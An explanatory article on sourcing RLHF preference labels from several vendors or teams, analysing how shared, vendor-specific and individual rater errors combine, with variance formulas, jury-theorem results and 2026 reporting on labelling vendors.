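# Sourcing preference labels from several vendors and teams: error independence and its costs

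## What does it mean to split preference labelling between vendors or teams?

Companies that develop language models pay people to compare the models' responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, and records which response is better. The developer collects many thousands of these judgements and uses them to train its model to give responses that people prefer, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers hire raters themselves, and others buy the judgements from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. A developer may also use several groups at once, such as two vendors, or a vendor for most of the work and an in-house team for the difficult part. A source is any vendor, regional pool of raters or in-house team that labels as a unit.

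Besides the many practical reasons for dividing the work, there is a statistical one. Two groups might make different mistakes, so that one group's labels dilute or expose the other's errors. How well this works depends on how separate the groups are. If two vendors draw on the same workers, or train their workers from the same guideline (the written instructions on what counts as the better response), the second vendor will repeat many of the first one's mistakes, and the developer will have added a second set of labelling habits to the data for little benefit.

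AI models now produce much of this feedback, and more cheaply than people do. But Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage competitors can't easily copy, so the choice of whom to buy it from still matters.

### From a label to a reward

A preference label records a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better, and sometimes how much better. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book. Two responses name the capital of France. Response A is just "Paris", while response B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater prefers B, so the label is "B over A". Some rating scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while an early scale at Anthropic had eight points and no tie, which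 forced raters to choose. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response was preferred.

The labels then go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The standard way to train one rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss that training minimises is

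loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward model's score. Suppose the model currently gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. It then puts the probability that a rater prefers B at σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, and training moves the scores towards the rater's choice. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, because, as Lambert points out, only differences count.

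The formula has no term for who gave the label, so labels from every source count equally unless a developer adds one. Training one reward model on all the labels without marking their source is called pooling. If ten raters judge the Paris pair and seven choose B, the loss over the ten labels is lowest when B scores about 0.85 above A, which corresponds to a 0.7 probability of choosing B. Scattered disagreement therefore narrows the gap between the two scores but doesn't change their order. If all ten raters choose the worse response, the order flips, and the developer can't detect the mistake from those ten labels.

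### Three kinds of error

Developers collect preferences largely for questions that have no single right answer, so a workable definition of an error is a label that differs from the one a careful rater would give under the developer's intended standard. The chosen response need not be good, only better than the alternative shown. Some disagreement between raters is not error, because the standard leaves the case open. Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal among the field's unsettled questions.

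If a tired rater labelling the Paris pair means to choose B but clicks on A, that is an individual error, the part of a rater's error that no other rater shares. It doesn't make a colleague at the next desk any more likely to get that item wrong.

Suppose one vendor's trainers teach their raters to favour the shortest correct answer to a factual question, though the developer wanted some context. That vendor's raters will all tend to choose A, while another vendor's raters will not. This is a source effect, an error shared by the raters of one source but not by those of other sources. Hiring more raters at the same vendor does not reduce this error.

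Suppose instead that the user had asked for a one-word answer. Raters at both vendors may still choose B because it is longer and looks better informed. That would be a shared error, one that raters from every source make. A preference for length is one of several known biases in preference data. Others include sycophancy, which is rewarding responses that agree with or flatter the user, and prefix bias, which is giving too much weight to a response's opening words. Lambert says many such biases reflect issues within people and often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give an annotation company. They are good candidates for shared error because people at any vendor may have them, but how far vendors share any given bias has to be measured.

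Error correlation measures how much more often two raters or sources are wrong on the same items than they would be by chance. Two sources that each mislabel 20% of items will both be wrong on about 4% if their errors are unrelated. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will both be wrong on 20%, and the second source will not correct any of the first's errors.

Shared errors matter more once a developer optimises a language model against the reward model. Individual labellers' errors largely cancel out over many pairs, so they offer no consistent way to raise the score. But when labellers all make the same error, the reward model learns it as if it were a real preference, and optimisation then amplifies it in the language model's behaviour.

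The publisher Manning, in its summary of the textbook's chapter on synthetic data, describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI-generated labels as the reverse. If that is right, much of the error in human labels varies from rater to rater, and adding raters at one vendor would reduce it about as well as adding a second vendor. But this is only a rule of thumb, and "low" bias means low compared with AI feedback. It also doesn't apply if raters let an AI tool make their judgements.

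### Four ways to divide the work

"Using two vendors" can describe quite different arrangements, and they differ in whether any item ever gets a second opinion.

| Arrangement | Example | Sources per item | What the developer can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by domain or language | One vendor labels code, another labels Japanese conversations | One | Very little, since subject matter and source change together |
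| Division into batches | Two vendors each take half of a pool of general prompts | One | Averages, provided the developer allots the prompts at random |
| Same items to several sources | Two vendors label the same 2,000 pairs | Two or more | The labels on each item |
| Separate guidelines | Each source works from its own instructions | Depends on which of the other arrangements it accompanies | The combined effect of source and guideline |

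Under the first two arrangements, each item goes to only one source, so there is no second label to check the first against, and the vendors' independence cannot help correct a wrong label. Neither arrangement reduces errors that the vendors share, but dividing by batch can limit the effect of a bias particular to one of them. If one of two vendors favours short answers and each labels half the items, only half the labels reflect that preference, and the reward model learns a compromise. Dividing by domain does not limit such a bias within a domain. For example, a vendor that labels all the Japanese conversations sets the whole standard for Japanese. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a published dataset labelled by two vendors, is largely divided by domain.

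Giving the same items to several sources is the only one of these arrangements that lets a developer see whether the sources make errors on the same items, but it costs more per item. With a budget of 10,000 labels, one vendor can label 10,000 different pairs, and two vendors given separate batches can label 5,000 each. If both vendors label the same items, they cover only 5,000 pairs in total. A developer can compromise by sending a few hundred items to both vendors, known as an overlap set, and dividing the rest between them. If two labels for the same item disagree, at least one of them departs from the standard, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

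Any of the other three arrangements can also have separate guidelines, even if nobody chose to have them. Lambert describes the buyer and vendor agreeing on detailed instructions after they settle the contract. A developer with two contracts therefore goes through two rounds of questions, corner cases and amendments, and has to keep the versions aligned if it wants both vendors to work from the same text.

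### How developers buy labels

Buyers get preference labels through fairly short contracts. In an example Lambert describes, a smaller contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, and the vendor delivers a batch each week. The first weeks are for calibration, when raters learn to apply the buyer's standard. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, and hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Larger contracts vary a good deal. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

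The best labels are for responses from the model that the developer is currently training, or a closely related one. Labels on an old model's responses lose value, so a batch may be out of date if the developer can't use it in training immediately. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on human data that never contributes to a final model.

Lambert does not discuss what this means for splitting the work, but a second vendor presumably needs its own calibration weeks and produces its own early batches that have to be discarded. Two contracts of $500,000 therefore probably yield fewer usable labels than one of $1 million. It is also hard to compare a vendor in its first week with one in its fifth, because they differ in experience and their raters may be judging responses from different versions of the model.

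Most public per-item prices are for data other than preference labels. For example, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data market, reports quotations of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's behaviour in an application and about 10,000 yuan for a complete workplace task. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors at Mercor, a large San Francisco vendor, receive 60–70% of what the company bills. The remainder has to cover recruitment, management, checking and profit.

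### Why use more than one source?

The most obvious reason to use more than one vendor is capacity. Lambert says vendors are limited by the number of people they can organise, and tend to serve customers with large budgets and famous names first. Buyers must book labelling for mathematical reasoning and coding weeks in advance. If a developer has a short training window and its vendor can fill only half the order, it has good reason to hire a second.

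The need for expertise and for different languages also leads developers to split labelling. Huxiu reports that model companies can hardly cover law, medicine and science with internal teams, so vendors find the specialists and the developer keeps the final quality check. It adds that developers can train on different fields separately and then merge the gains into one model, which makes it easy to divide the work by domain. Some labelling still happens in-house, and the same article describes Chinese laboratories where research groups label data while they wait for computing time.

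Price is also a factor. Vendors often discount their first batches to win a customer, and according to Lambert, some have delivered what they had contracted for only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A buyer with an alternative can more easily bargain or leave. Huxiu describes developers that now test purchased data by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

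Two events in 2026 showed why security of supply matters. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that in late March attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The tainted versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. The attack reached several companies, including Mercor, which lost control of about four terabytes of data. Mercor's customers worried less about the personal records than about their own data selection methods and labelling protocols, which the breach may have exposed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as a company spokesman confirmed (Bindley, *USA*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Mercor later called the impact on customer and contractor data "very limited", and its business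 did not suffer for long. It raised $750 million in November, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

Sama, a contractor with offices in Nairobi, fared worse. It announced more than 1,000 redundancies in April after Meta gave notice to end its engagement there, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama was liquidating by November and blamed lawsuits. The reports do not establish that either company's interrupted work was preference labelling, but a supplier of labels can fail in the same ways.

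A second vendor protects a developer against such interruptions if it is already trained and working, since calibrating a new one takes a long time. The Mercor breach is also an argument against using more vendors, because each one holds another copy of the developer's guidelines. Mercor was serving several competing laboratories at once.

Using many intermediaries is normal. Arends cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. The figure covers all data work, so it does not show how many sources each company uses for preference labels.

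The remaining reason to use several vendors is independence of error, but there is much less public evidence that it motivates developers. Lambert's account of contracting does not mention it, and no developer in the 2026 reporting on Mercor, Sama or the Chinese data market gives it as a reason for using several vendors. Meta's Llama 2 paper notes that annotations from different vendors led to markedly different models, but concludes that developers should check what they buy. Developers publish so little about procurement that their silence is weak evidence, and some may well value independence privately. Still, a developer acting on the publicly stated reasons would mostly divide the work by domain or into batches. It would have little reason to pay two vendors to label the same item, and even less to check whether they share workers.

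## How much error can a second vendor remove in principle?

If a developer pays two vendors to label the same items and averages their answers, some of the error cancels. The developer can calculate how much with basic statistics if they know, or guess, how much error the vendors share. The calculation is simplest for ratings on a numerical scale, such as one from −4 (response A is much better) to +4 (response B is much better).

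### The variance of an average rating

On a numerical scale, a rater's error is the score given minus the score that the developer's standard calls for, and the three kinds of error simply add up:

error = shared error + source effect + individual error

Each part changes from item to item. A habit of favouring long answers, for instance, pushes the score towards A on one item and towards B on the next, depending on which response is longer. Assume that each part averages zero over many items, that the parts are unrelated to one another, and that one vendor's source effect is unrelated to another's. Let S, V and U be the variances (the average squared sizes) of the shared error, the source effect and the individual error. If m sources supply k raters each, and the developer averages all mk scores for an item, the error in that average has the variance

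S + V/m + U/(mk)

Every score contains the same shared error, so averaging does not change S. Averaging divides the variance of the m unrelated source effects by m, and the variance of the mk individual errors by mk. Hiring more raters at the same vendors therefore reduces only the individual part, while hiring more vendors also reduces the source part.

As an illustration, let S = 0.20, V = 0.10 and U = 0.70, so that a single rater's error has a variance of 1. The large U fits Manning's description of human labels as noisy but low in bias. The developer can afford six raters per item.

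| Six raters | Shared | Source | Individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor, six raters | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.417 |
| Two vendors, three raters each | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.117 | 0.367 |
| Three vendors, two raters each | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.117 | 0.350 |

Most of the improvement comes from using six raters instead of one, which cuts the variance from 1 to 0.417 even with a single vendor. Moving three of the six to a second vendor reduces it by a further 0.05, about an eighth of the remaining variance. Adding a third vendor reduces it by only 0.017 more. A developer could match the two-vendor result with one vendor by hiring 11 raters per item instead of six. However many raters it hired, the variance could not fall below 0.30 with one vendor, or below 0.20 with any number of vendors.

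With the total number of raters fixed, going from one vendor to two reduces the total error variance by exactly V/2, where V is the variance of the source effect. The case for a second vendor therefore depends on the size of V. If the source effect and the individual error each had a variance of 0.40, the same change would reduce the total from 0.667 to 0.467.

The formula also assumes that both vendors' raters are equally careful. If individual errors at the second vendor had twice the variance (1.40 instead of 0.70), averaging three raters from each vendor would give a variance of 0.425, slightly higher than with six raters from the first vendor alone. The developer could give the noisier vendor less weight, but would first need to find out which vendor is noisier.

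### When the vendors overlap

If two vendors share workers or trainers, their source effects will probably correlate. With a correlation of ρ, the average of two source effects has a variance of V(1 + ρ)/2 instead of V/2. With ρ = 0.5, the source part in the example is 0.075, and the total for two vendors with three raters each rises from 0.367 to 0.392. The overlap halves the reduction from adding the second vendor, from 0.05 to 0.025. Eight raters at a single vendor would give a slightly lower total, 0.388.

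For any number of sources with the same correlation between each pair, the source part is

ρV + (1 − ρ)V/m

The piece ρV doesn't shrink as m grows, so it behaves like shared error. At ρ = 0.5, a developer that believes it has S = 0.20 and V = 0.10 in effect has S = 0.25 and V = 0.05. At ρ = 1, a second vendor removes no more error than extra raters at the first would. The correlation could also be negative, for example if one vendor's raters leaned towards short answers and the other's towards long ones. These biases would partly cancel and the gain would exceed V/2, though a developer could hardly count on this before comparing the two vendors.

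### How many raters per vendor?

Each vendor brings costs of its own, such as calibration, contract management and checking. Suppose these come to an amount a for every item that the vendor labels, and that each label costs b. With m vendors and k raters at each, an item costs m(a + kb). If the developer has a budget B per item, it can afford m = B/(a + kb) vendors. Putting this into the variance formula and leaving out S, which no choice of m or k affects, gives

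(a + kb)(V + U/k)/B = (aV + bU + kbV + aU/k)/B

Only two terms depend on k. The term kbV grows with k, because money spent on more raters per vendor leaves less for vendors. The term aU/k shrinks, because larger teams spread each vendor's overhead over more labels. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k = √( (a/b) × (U/V) )

Survey designers face the same problem when they decide how many towns to visit and how many households to interview in each.

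Suppose calibrating and managing a vendor costs $20,000, the vendor labels 5,000 items, and each label costs $2. The overhead is then $4 per item, and the cost ratio a/b is 2. With U/V = 7, as in the example, the best number of raters per vendor is about 3.7. If half of V is shared between vendors, U/V doubles to 14 and the best number rises to about 5.3, so the developer should use fewer vendors with larger teams.

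The number of vendors must be a whole number, so the next table compares specific plans, using a budget of 12 times the price of one label and the same illustrative variances.

| Plan at equal cost | Variance if source effects are unrelated | Variance if half of V is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, ten raters | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Two vendors, four raters each | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| Three vendors, two raters each | 0.350 | 0.383 |
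| Four vendors, one rater each | 0.400 | 0.438 |

Two vendors are the best choice in both columns, but their lead over a single vendor drops from about 0.03 to less than 0.01. With four vendors the developer spends so much on overhead that it would do better with one.

The result depends on how many items share the overhead. A developer that calibrates a new vendor for an overlap set of only 500 items pays $40 of overhead per item. The cost ratio is then 20 and the rule gives about 12 raters per vendor, which in practice means staying with one vendor. If both vendors already work for the developer on other items, the extra overhead is close to zero, and the best plan is one rater from each of as many vendors as possible. The rule applies only if the developer wants several labels per item, and the same money could instead buy labels for new pairs.

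### What dependent judges are worth

Decision analysts worked on this problem long before language models, because people who consult several forecasters or doctors face it too. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose estimation errors correlate, mostly under a normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the result for J experts with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The equivalent number of independent experts is

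n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, n approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Experts whose errors correlate at 0.30 are together worth at most 3.3 independent experts, however many the client hires.

The variance formula can also be expressed as an equivalent number of independent raters. In the example, two raters at the same vendor share S + V, so their errors correlate at 0.30, while two raters at different vendors share only S, so theirs correlate at 0.20. Six raters at one vendor are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.30) = 2.4 independent raters, and dividing the single-rater variance of 1 by 2.4 gives 0.417, as before. Splitting the six across two vendors raises the equivalent to 2.7, and across three vendors to 2.9. No matter how many raters are added, the equivalent cannot exceed 3.3 with one vendor or 5 with unlimited vendors.

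Correlations between real experts are often much higher than this. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. In other studies the figures were 0.76 to 0.79 for medical judgements, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts. By a related formula from Hogarth (1978), the average of the 13 *Time* forecasts should correlate with the true figures only about 1.26 times as strongly as one typical forecast does.

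However, these correlations are between judgements, while V and S concern errors. Two forecasters who are always right agree perfectly but share no errors. If a developer's vendors agree on 85% of items, the developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the vendors are accurate or make the same mistakes.

Hogarth also showed that an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better individual record. For a developer choosing a second vendor, this favours one that makes different mistakes over one that is slightly more accurate but works like the first. Jacobs's *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* reaches a similar view for combinations of probability estimates. A group of dependent experts is equivalent to some number of independent ones, which can be calculated exactly in some cases and only bounded in others. Jacobs calls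 for training that makes experts relatively independent, or for ways of combining them that model their dependence.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel performed. Dependence between the experts' central forecasts made the panel's stated ranges fit the outcomes less well, but it lowered the average percentage error. These experts sometimes missed by enormous factors, which raters on a nine-point scale can't do, so the finding may not carry over to preference data. Developers still have reason to check how a second vendor affects the result they care about, instead of assuming that less dependence always helps.

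### Why separate judges make similar judgements

Raters at two vendors may never meet, but they read the same two responses. Broomell and Budescu built a model of how much correlation this alone can produce. In the model, each judge sees a set of cues, gives each cue a weight, adds them up and makes some random error:

judgement = Σ (weight × cue) + noise

The cues for a preference label might be a response's length, its tone, the number of facts in it and whether its code runs. The correlation between two judges rises with the number of cues, the similarity of the judges' weights and the correlation among the cues themselves. It falls as the judges become noisier or concentrate on fewer cues. Over most of the realistic range, the correlation among the cues matters most. For example, if longer responses usually contain more facts and better formatting, a rater who cares about length and one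 who cares about formatting will mostly choose the same response.

With three or more cues, the model's judges are uncorrelated only if the cues are unrelated and the judges pay attention to entirely different ones. The two researchers consider this very rare.

They tested the model on 16 self-described experts from fantasy baseball leagues, who estimated players' value from a few statistics without seeing their names. Each of four groups saw different statistics. In a group whose four statistics correlated at 0.74, the experts' estimates correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with a predicted 0.92. In another, whose four statistics correlated at 0.49, the estimates correlated at 0.77, compared with a predicted 0.85. The model's predictions ranked the four groups' correlations in the correct order, although each group had only three to five people. As in preference labelling, everyone in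 a group judged from the same material, but these experts were estimating numbers, and they had a hobby in common rather than an employer.

The model suggests that adding a vendor whose raters weigh the same cues differently will help less than a developer might hope. A separate guideline mainly changes those weights. In a simulation with eight moderately correlated cues, in which all judges agreed on which four mattered most, changing the weights had little effect on how strongly the judges correlated. A vendor whose raters look at different cues can help more. If one vendor's raters only read a piece of code and the other's run it, the second group can notice failures that the first could not see.

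*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* provides some indirect support. The study compared averaging several experts' assessments of correlations with averaging one expert's assessments from several methods. Both improved the result, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more. By analogy, a developer would gain more from new raters than from having the same raters judge each pair under a second set of instructions. The analogy is loose because the study did not involve vendors or guidelines.

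A low correlation can also be a sign of noisy labels. Raters who click at random produce labels that don't correlate with anyone else's, and in the model, noise lowers the correlation between judges just as relying on different cues does. Broomell and Budescu point out that no reasonable client would seek out unreliable experts just because they appear uncorrelated.

### What a reliability figure leaves out

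To use any of these formulas, a developer has to estimate S, V and U. The usual statistic for a labelled dataset is inter-rater reliability, which measures how well single ratings agree after allowing for chance. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that this is the wrong statistic when users of the dataset see only averages. They propose measuring how well the average of k ratings agrees with the average of another k ratings of the same items.

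They demonstrated it on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10, with 13 ratings per pair. The researchers collected the ratings again, twice, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and compared the two new sets. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574. Averages of 13 had a reliability of 0.940. A formula from 1910, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts this rise closely. If R is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k is

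kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

So mediocre raters can produce a very repeatable average, because averaging reduces their individual errors. But both new sets came from the same platform and used the same guidelines. If something in the guidelines misled the raters, it misled both groups, and their shared mistake increased the measured reliability.

High agreement between raters at one vendor can hide a large shared error. Suppose the errors have the illustrative variances and the true scores have a variance of 1 across items. Averages from two separate groups of six raters at the same vendor would then correlate at 0.92, even though the error in each average has a variance of 0.417. Of that, 0.30 would remain however many raters the vendor added. If the two groups came from different vendors, the correlation would be 0.85. A developer that measured both correlations could use the gap to estimate V.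 It could not estimate S this way, because an error that both vendors make on the same items looks just like a real difference between those items. To estimate S, the developer needs some items whose correct label it knows by other means.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the single-rater figure alongside the new one. The Spearman–Brown calculation applies to averages of numerical ratings, and they know of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes between two options, which limits its use for preference data. A developer can measure the reliability of majority votes directly, but it has to pay for the whole set of labels twice.

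### Where majority votes behave differently

When a developer trains on every rater's choice between A and B separately, the result depends on the share of raters who prefer B. A share is an average, so the variance formula still describes it reasonably well, although individual error will be larger on close calls than on obvious ones. If the developer keeps only the majority choice, the formula can be badly wrong.

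In the numerical example, adding a second label from a different vendor cuts the variance from 1 to 0.60. When two equally accurate vendors each cast one vote instead, the combined label is right exactly as often as a single one, however independent their errors are. If the votes agree, the second changes nothing, and if they disagree, the developer has to pick one at random.

The second label is useful because it shows which items the vendors disagree on. If two vendors are each wrong on 20% of items, as before, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of items, and 94% of those agreed labels are right. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they agree on 84% of items, but only 86% of the agreed labels are right. The developer can send the disputed items to a third rater or drop them, but can't use disagreement to find the items that both vendors got wrong.

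Condorcet's jury theorem is the classical result for larger groups. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows. On an item where a shared bias leaves each rater with a 40% chance of choosing the better response, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. Adding more raters with that bias makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even if they come from a second vendor.

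Independence is the less realistic assumption, and several authors have relaxed it. *More, better or different?* (2024) credits Ladha with proving a version of the theorem in 1992 for voters whose votes are not independent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) explains that such versions have to limit the average correlation between votes as well as require competence, because adding voters who will vote the same way as the rest helps little.

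One common model of dependence adds an opinion leader who influences how the others vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this influence into ordinary correlations, so results from one kind of model can be applied to the other. A vendor's trainer could be such a leader. In a simple version, all raters are equally accurate, and each adopts the trainer's opinion on a random half of items and judges the rest alone. Any two raters' votes then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If two vendors' trainers teach the same opinions, raters from different vendors correlate as strongly as raters from the same vendor.

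Knowing the exact correlation between raters is not enough to determine how accurate their majority vote is. In the table below, three raters are each right on 70% of items. In both correlated patterns, every pair of raters has a correlation of 0.2, and the share of raters who are right has the same variance.

| Pattern, per 1,000 items | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
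|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | 343 | 441 | 189 | 27 | 78.4% |
| Correlated, errors pile up on a few items | 364 | 504 | 0 | 132 | 86.8% |
| Correlated, errors come in pairs | 496 | 108 | 396 | 0 | 60.4% |

When all three raters tend to be wrong on the same items, many of their errors fall on items the majority would have gotten wrong anyway, so the vote is more accurate than it would be with independent raters. When errors come in pairs, two wrong raters repeatedly outvote the one who is right, and the vote is less accurate than a single rater. Both patterns are extreme, and real data will probably lie between them, but the variance formula gives the same result for both.

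Kaniovski (2008) proves that, in one model, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy, and adding voters can lower it further until the group reaches a certain size, after which more voters help. For another family of distributions, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Because a single correlation figure is not enough to predict that accuracy, a developer that relies on majority votes has to look at how often two, three or more sources are wrong on the same item.

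Disagreement between sources is also easy to misread, because a developer should expect two vendors to disagree regularly even if both are good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a group of independent, equally accurate advisers will split with at least two votes on each side. They have AI models in mind, but the calculation applies equally to people. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet the group splits on about 61% of questions.

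Too little disagreement between vendors may be more worrying than too much. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a group that splits less often than independent voters of the same accuracy would. Easy questions and differences in accuracy can produce the same pattern, so an analyst has to adjust for both before treating any remaining deficit as evidence of dependence. With two vendors, a developer would need a set of items that both have labeled, a good estimate of each item's difficulty, and an independent check of each vendor's accuracy.

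## Do separate vendors have separate workers, training and incentives?

Separate vendors may still share workers, training, pay schemes or AI tools, and how much this makes their errors correlate is mostly unknown. The best experimental evidence is about AI tools, but it comes from a different labelling task. Most public evidence on workers and pay comes from surveys and interviews, which show why vendors might overlap but don't examine the labels.

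### People who work for several vendors

Raters have good reason to sign up with more than one vendor, because a single vendor rarely gives them steady work. *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg et al., 2018) reports on an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 people on five platforms where clients post small online tasks. In the 2017 round, 88% wanted more of this work, on average 11.6 extra hours a week. Asked why they weren't doing more, 58% said there weren't enough tasks.

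Better-paid work for AI laboratories can be just as irregular. The news site Bianet describes a communications specialist who worked through a vendor on a leading laboratory's project. After the project's workforce tripled, her hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes projects at Mercor that stopped without warning and left people waiting months for the next one.

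These motives for joining a second vendor don't show how many raters do so. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, estimates that the industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a way to earn money in 2024. The report's economists adjusted that figure for contractors who work on several platforms, so they evidently thought the practice was common enough to matter. But a developer can't use an industry-wide adjustment to work out how many raters its own two vendors share, and public counts for named vendors of preference labels are hard to find.

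*Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science*, a 2017 review by Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, concluded that the pool of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers that researchers sample from was surprisingly small and experienced, and that researchers were increasingly sharing participants. It also found that small studies over-represent the savviest workers, who use software and online communities to find new tasks quickly. By analogy, if a developer posts an overlap set of a few hundred items to an open pool, a small group of very active raters may take most of it.

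That review mostly concerned many clients using one platform, but different platforms can attract different people. In *Beyond the Turk* (2017), Peer, Brandimarte and colleagues compared participants from Mechanical Turk with those from two rivals, CrowdFlower and Prolific. People on the two rivals were more diverse, less familiar with common research tasks and less dishonest. These differences would be hard to explain if all three platforms drew on mostly the same workers. According to Stewart and colleagues, workers on Mechanical Turk were mainly American and Indian, while those on CrowdWorks were primarily Japanese. A developer that divides labelling between regions is therefore more likely to reach different people than one that hires two English-language platforms.

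Even when two vendors share many raters, the same person rarely judges the same item for both. Suppose each vendor has 1,000 raters, 400 of whom work for both, and each assigns items at random. Only about one item in 2,500 will go to the same person twice. Repeats are more common in narrow fields. If both vendors rely on the same 20 specialists in Japanese tax law, about one item in 20 will go to the same specialist twice, and the developer may mistake that person's two matching labels for agreement between two people.

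A larger problem is that shared raters can carry one vendor's habits to the other. Suppose 40% of vendor B's labels come from people who also work for vendor A and still judge the way A trained them to. If the developer buys one label per item from each vendor, the source effects in the two labels correlate at 0.4, and averaging removes 30% of the source variance instead of 50%. The overlap does almost no harm if these raters switch completely to B's standard when they work for B.

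### One company behind several names

Some apparently separate suppliers have the same owner. Bianet notes that Scale AI operates Outlier and Remotasks, and that DataAnnotation belongs to Surge AI. Brands under one owner may still have separate raters and trainers, so common ownership is a reason to ask about overlap but doesn't prove that their labels are dependent.

A recruiter or professional group can also send the same people to several vendors, although the two examples in the ifeng article involve only Mercor. One interviewee answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting from a company called Crossing Hurdles, and the link took her to a Mercor application page. Another, a screenwriter, heard of Mercor through a Facebook group for Writers Guild members.

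Sometimes vendors share a client's own system. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for SOMO, reports that Microsoft has for years hosted a labelling platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, that connects directly to the vendors Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. A client with such a platform can easily give all three workforces the same instructions and test questions. Other clients may be affected too. Tech Policy Press' *data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable* lists Appen and OneForma among Amazon's 18 suppliers of data work. If Amazon gave both the same job, some raters might already have learned to judge under Microsoft's rules, though neither source shows that this has happened.

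How many raters two vendors share probably depends on the type of vendor. Silva distinguishes outsourcing firms, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service, from crowdwork platforms, which offer tasks to large online pools of workers. Two outsourcing firms with offices in different countries are unlikely to share many raters, but two platforms that recruit online from the same country could share a lot. A firm can also subcontract to a platform, in which case the developer can learn little from the firm's name about who did the labelling.

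Replacing a vendor doesn't necessarily replace the raters either. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, it said the work would go to new suppliers. Appen's raters knew the project and had just lost their income from it, so they had good reason to apply to those suppliers. Silva doesn't trace where they went.

Secrecy makes this hard to check from outside. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Mercor's workers often don't know whose model they are training, because managers refer only to "the client". If they find out, their contracts forbid them to name the client even to colleagues. Someone who works for two vendors could therefore label for the same developer through both without realising it. The developer can check more easily, by requiring each vendor to disclose its subcontractors and asking both to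 compare encrypted identity or payment records and report only the number of matches.

### Shared tests and shared habits

Vendors with entirely different workers may still train them the same way. A developer that wants consistent labels will naturally send every vendor the same guideline, and often the same qualification test, which applicants must pass before they can label. The test also determines who becomes a rater.

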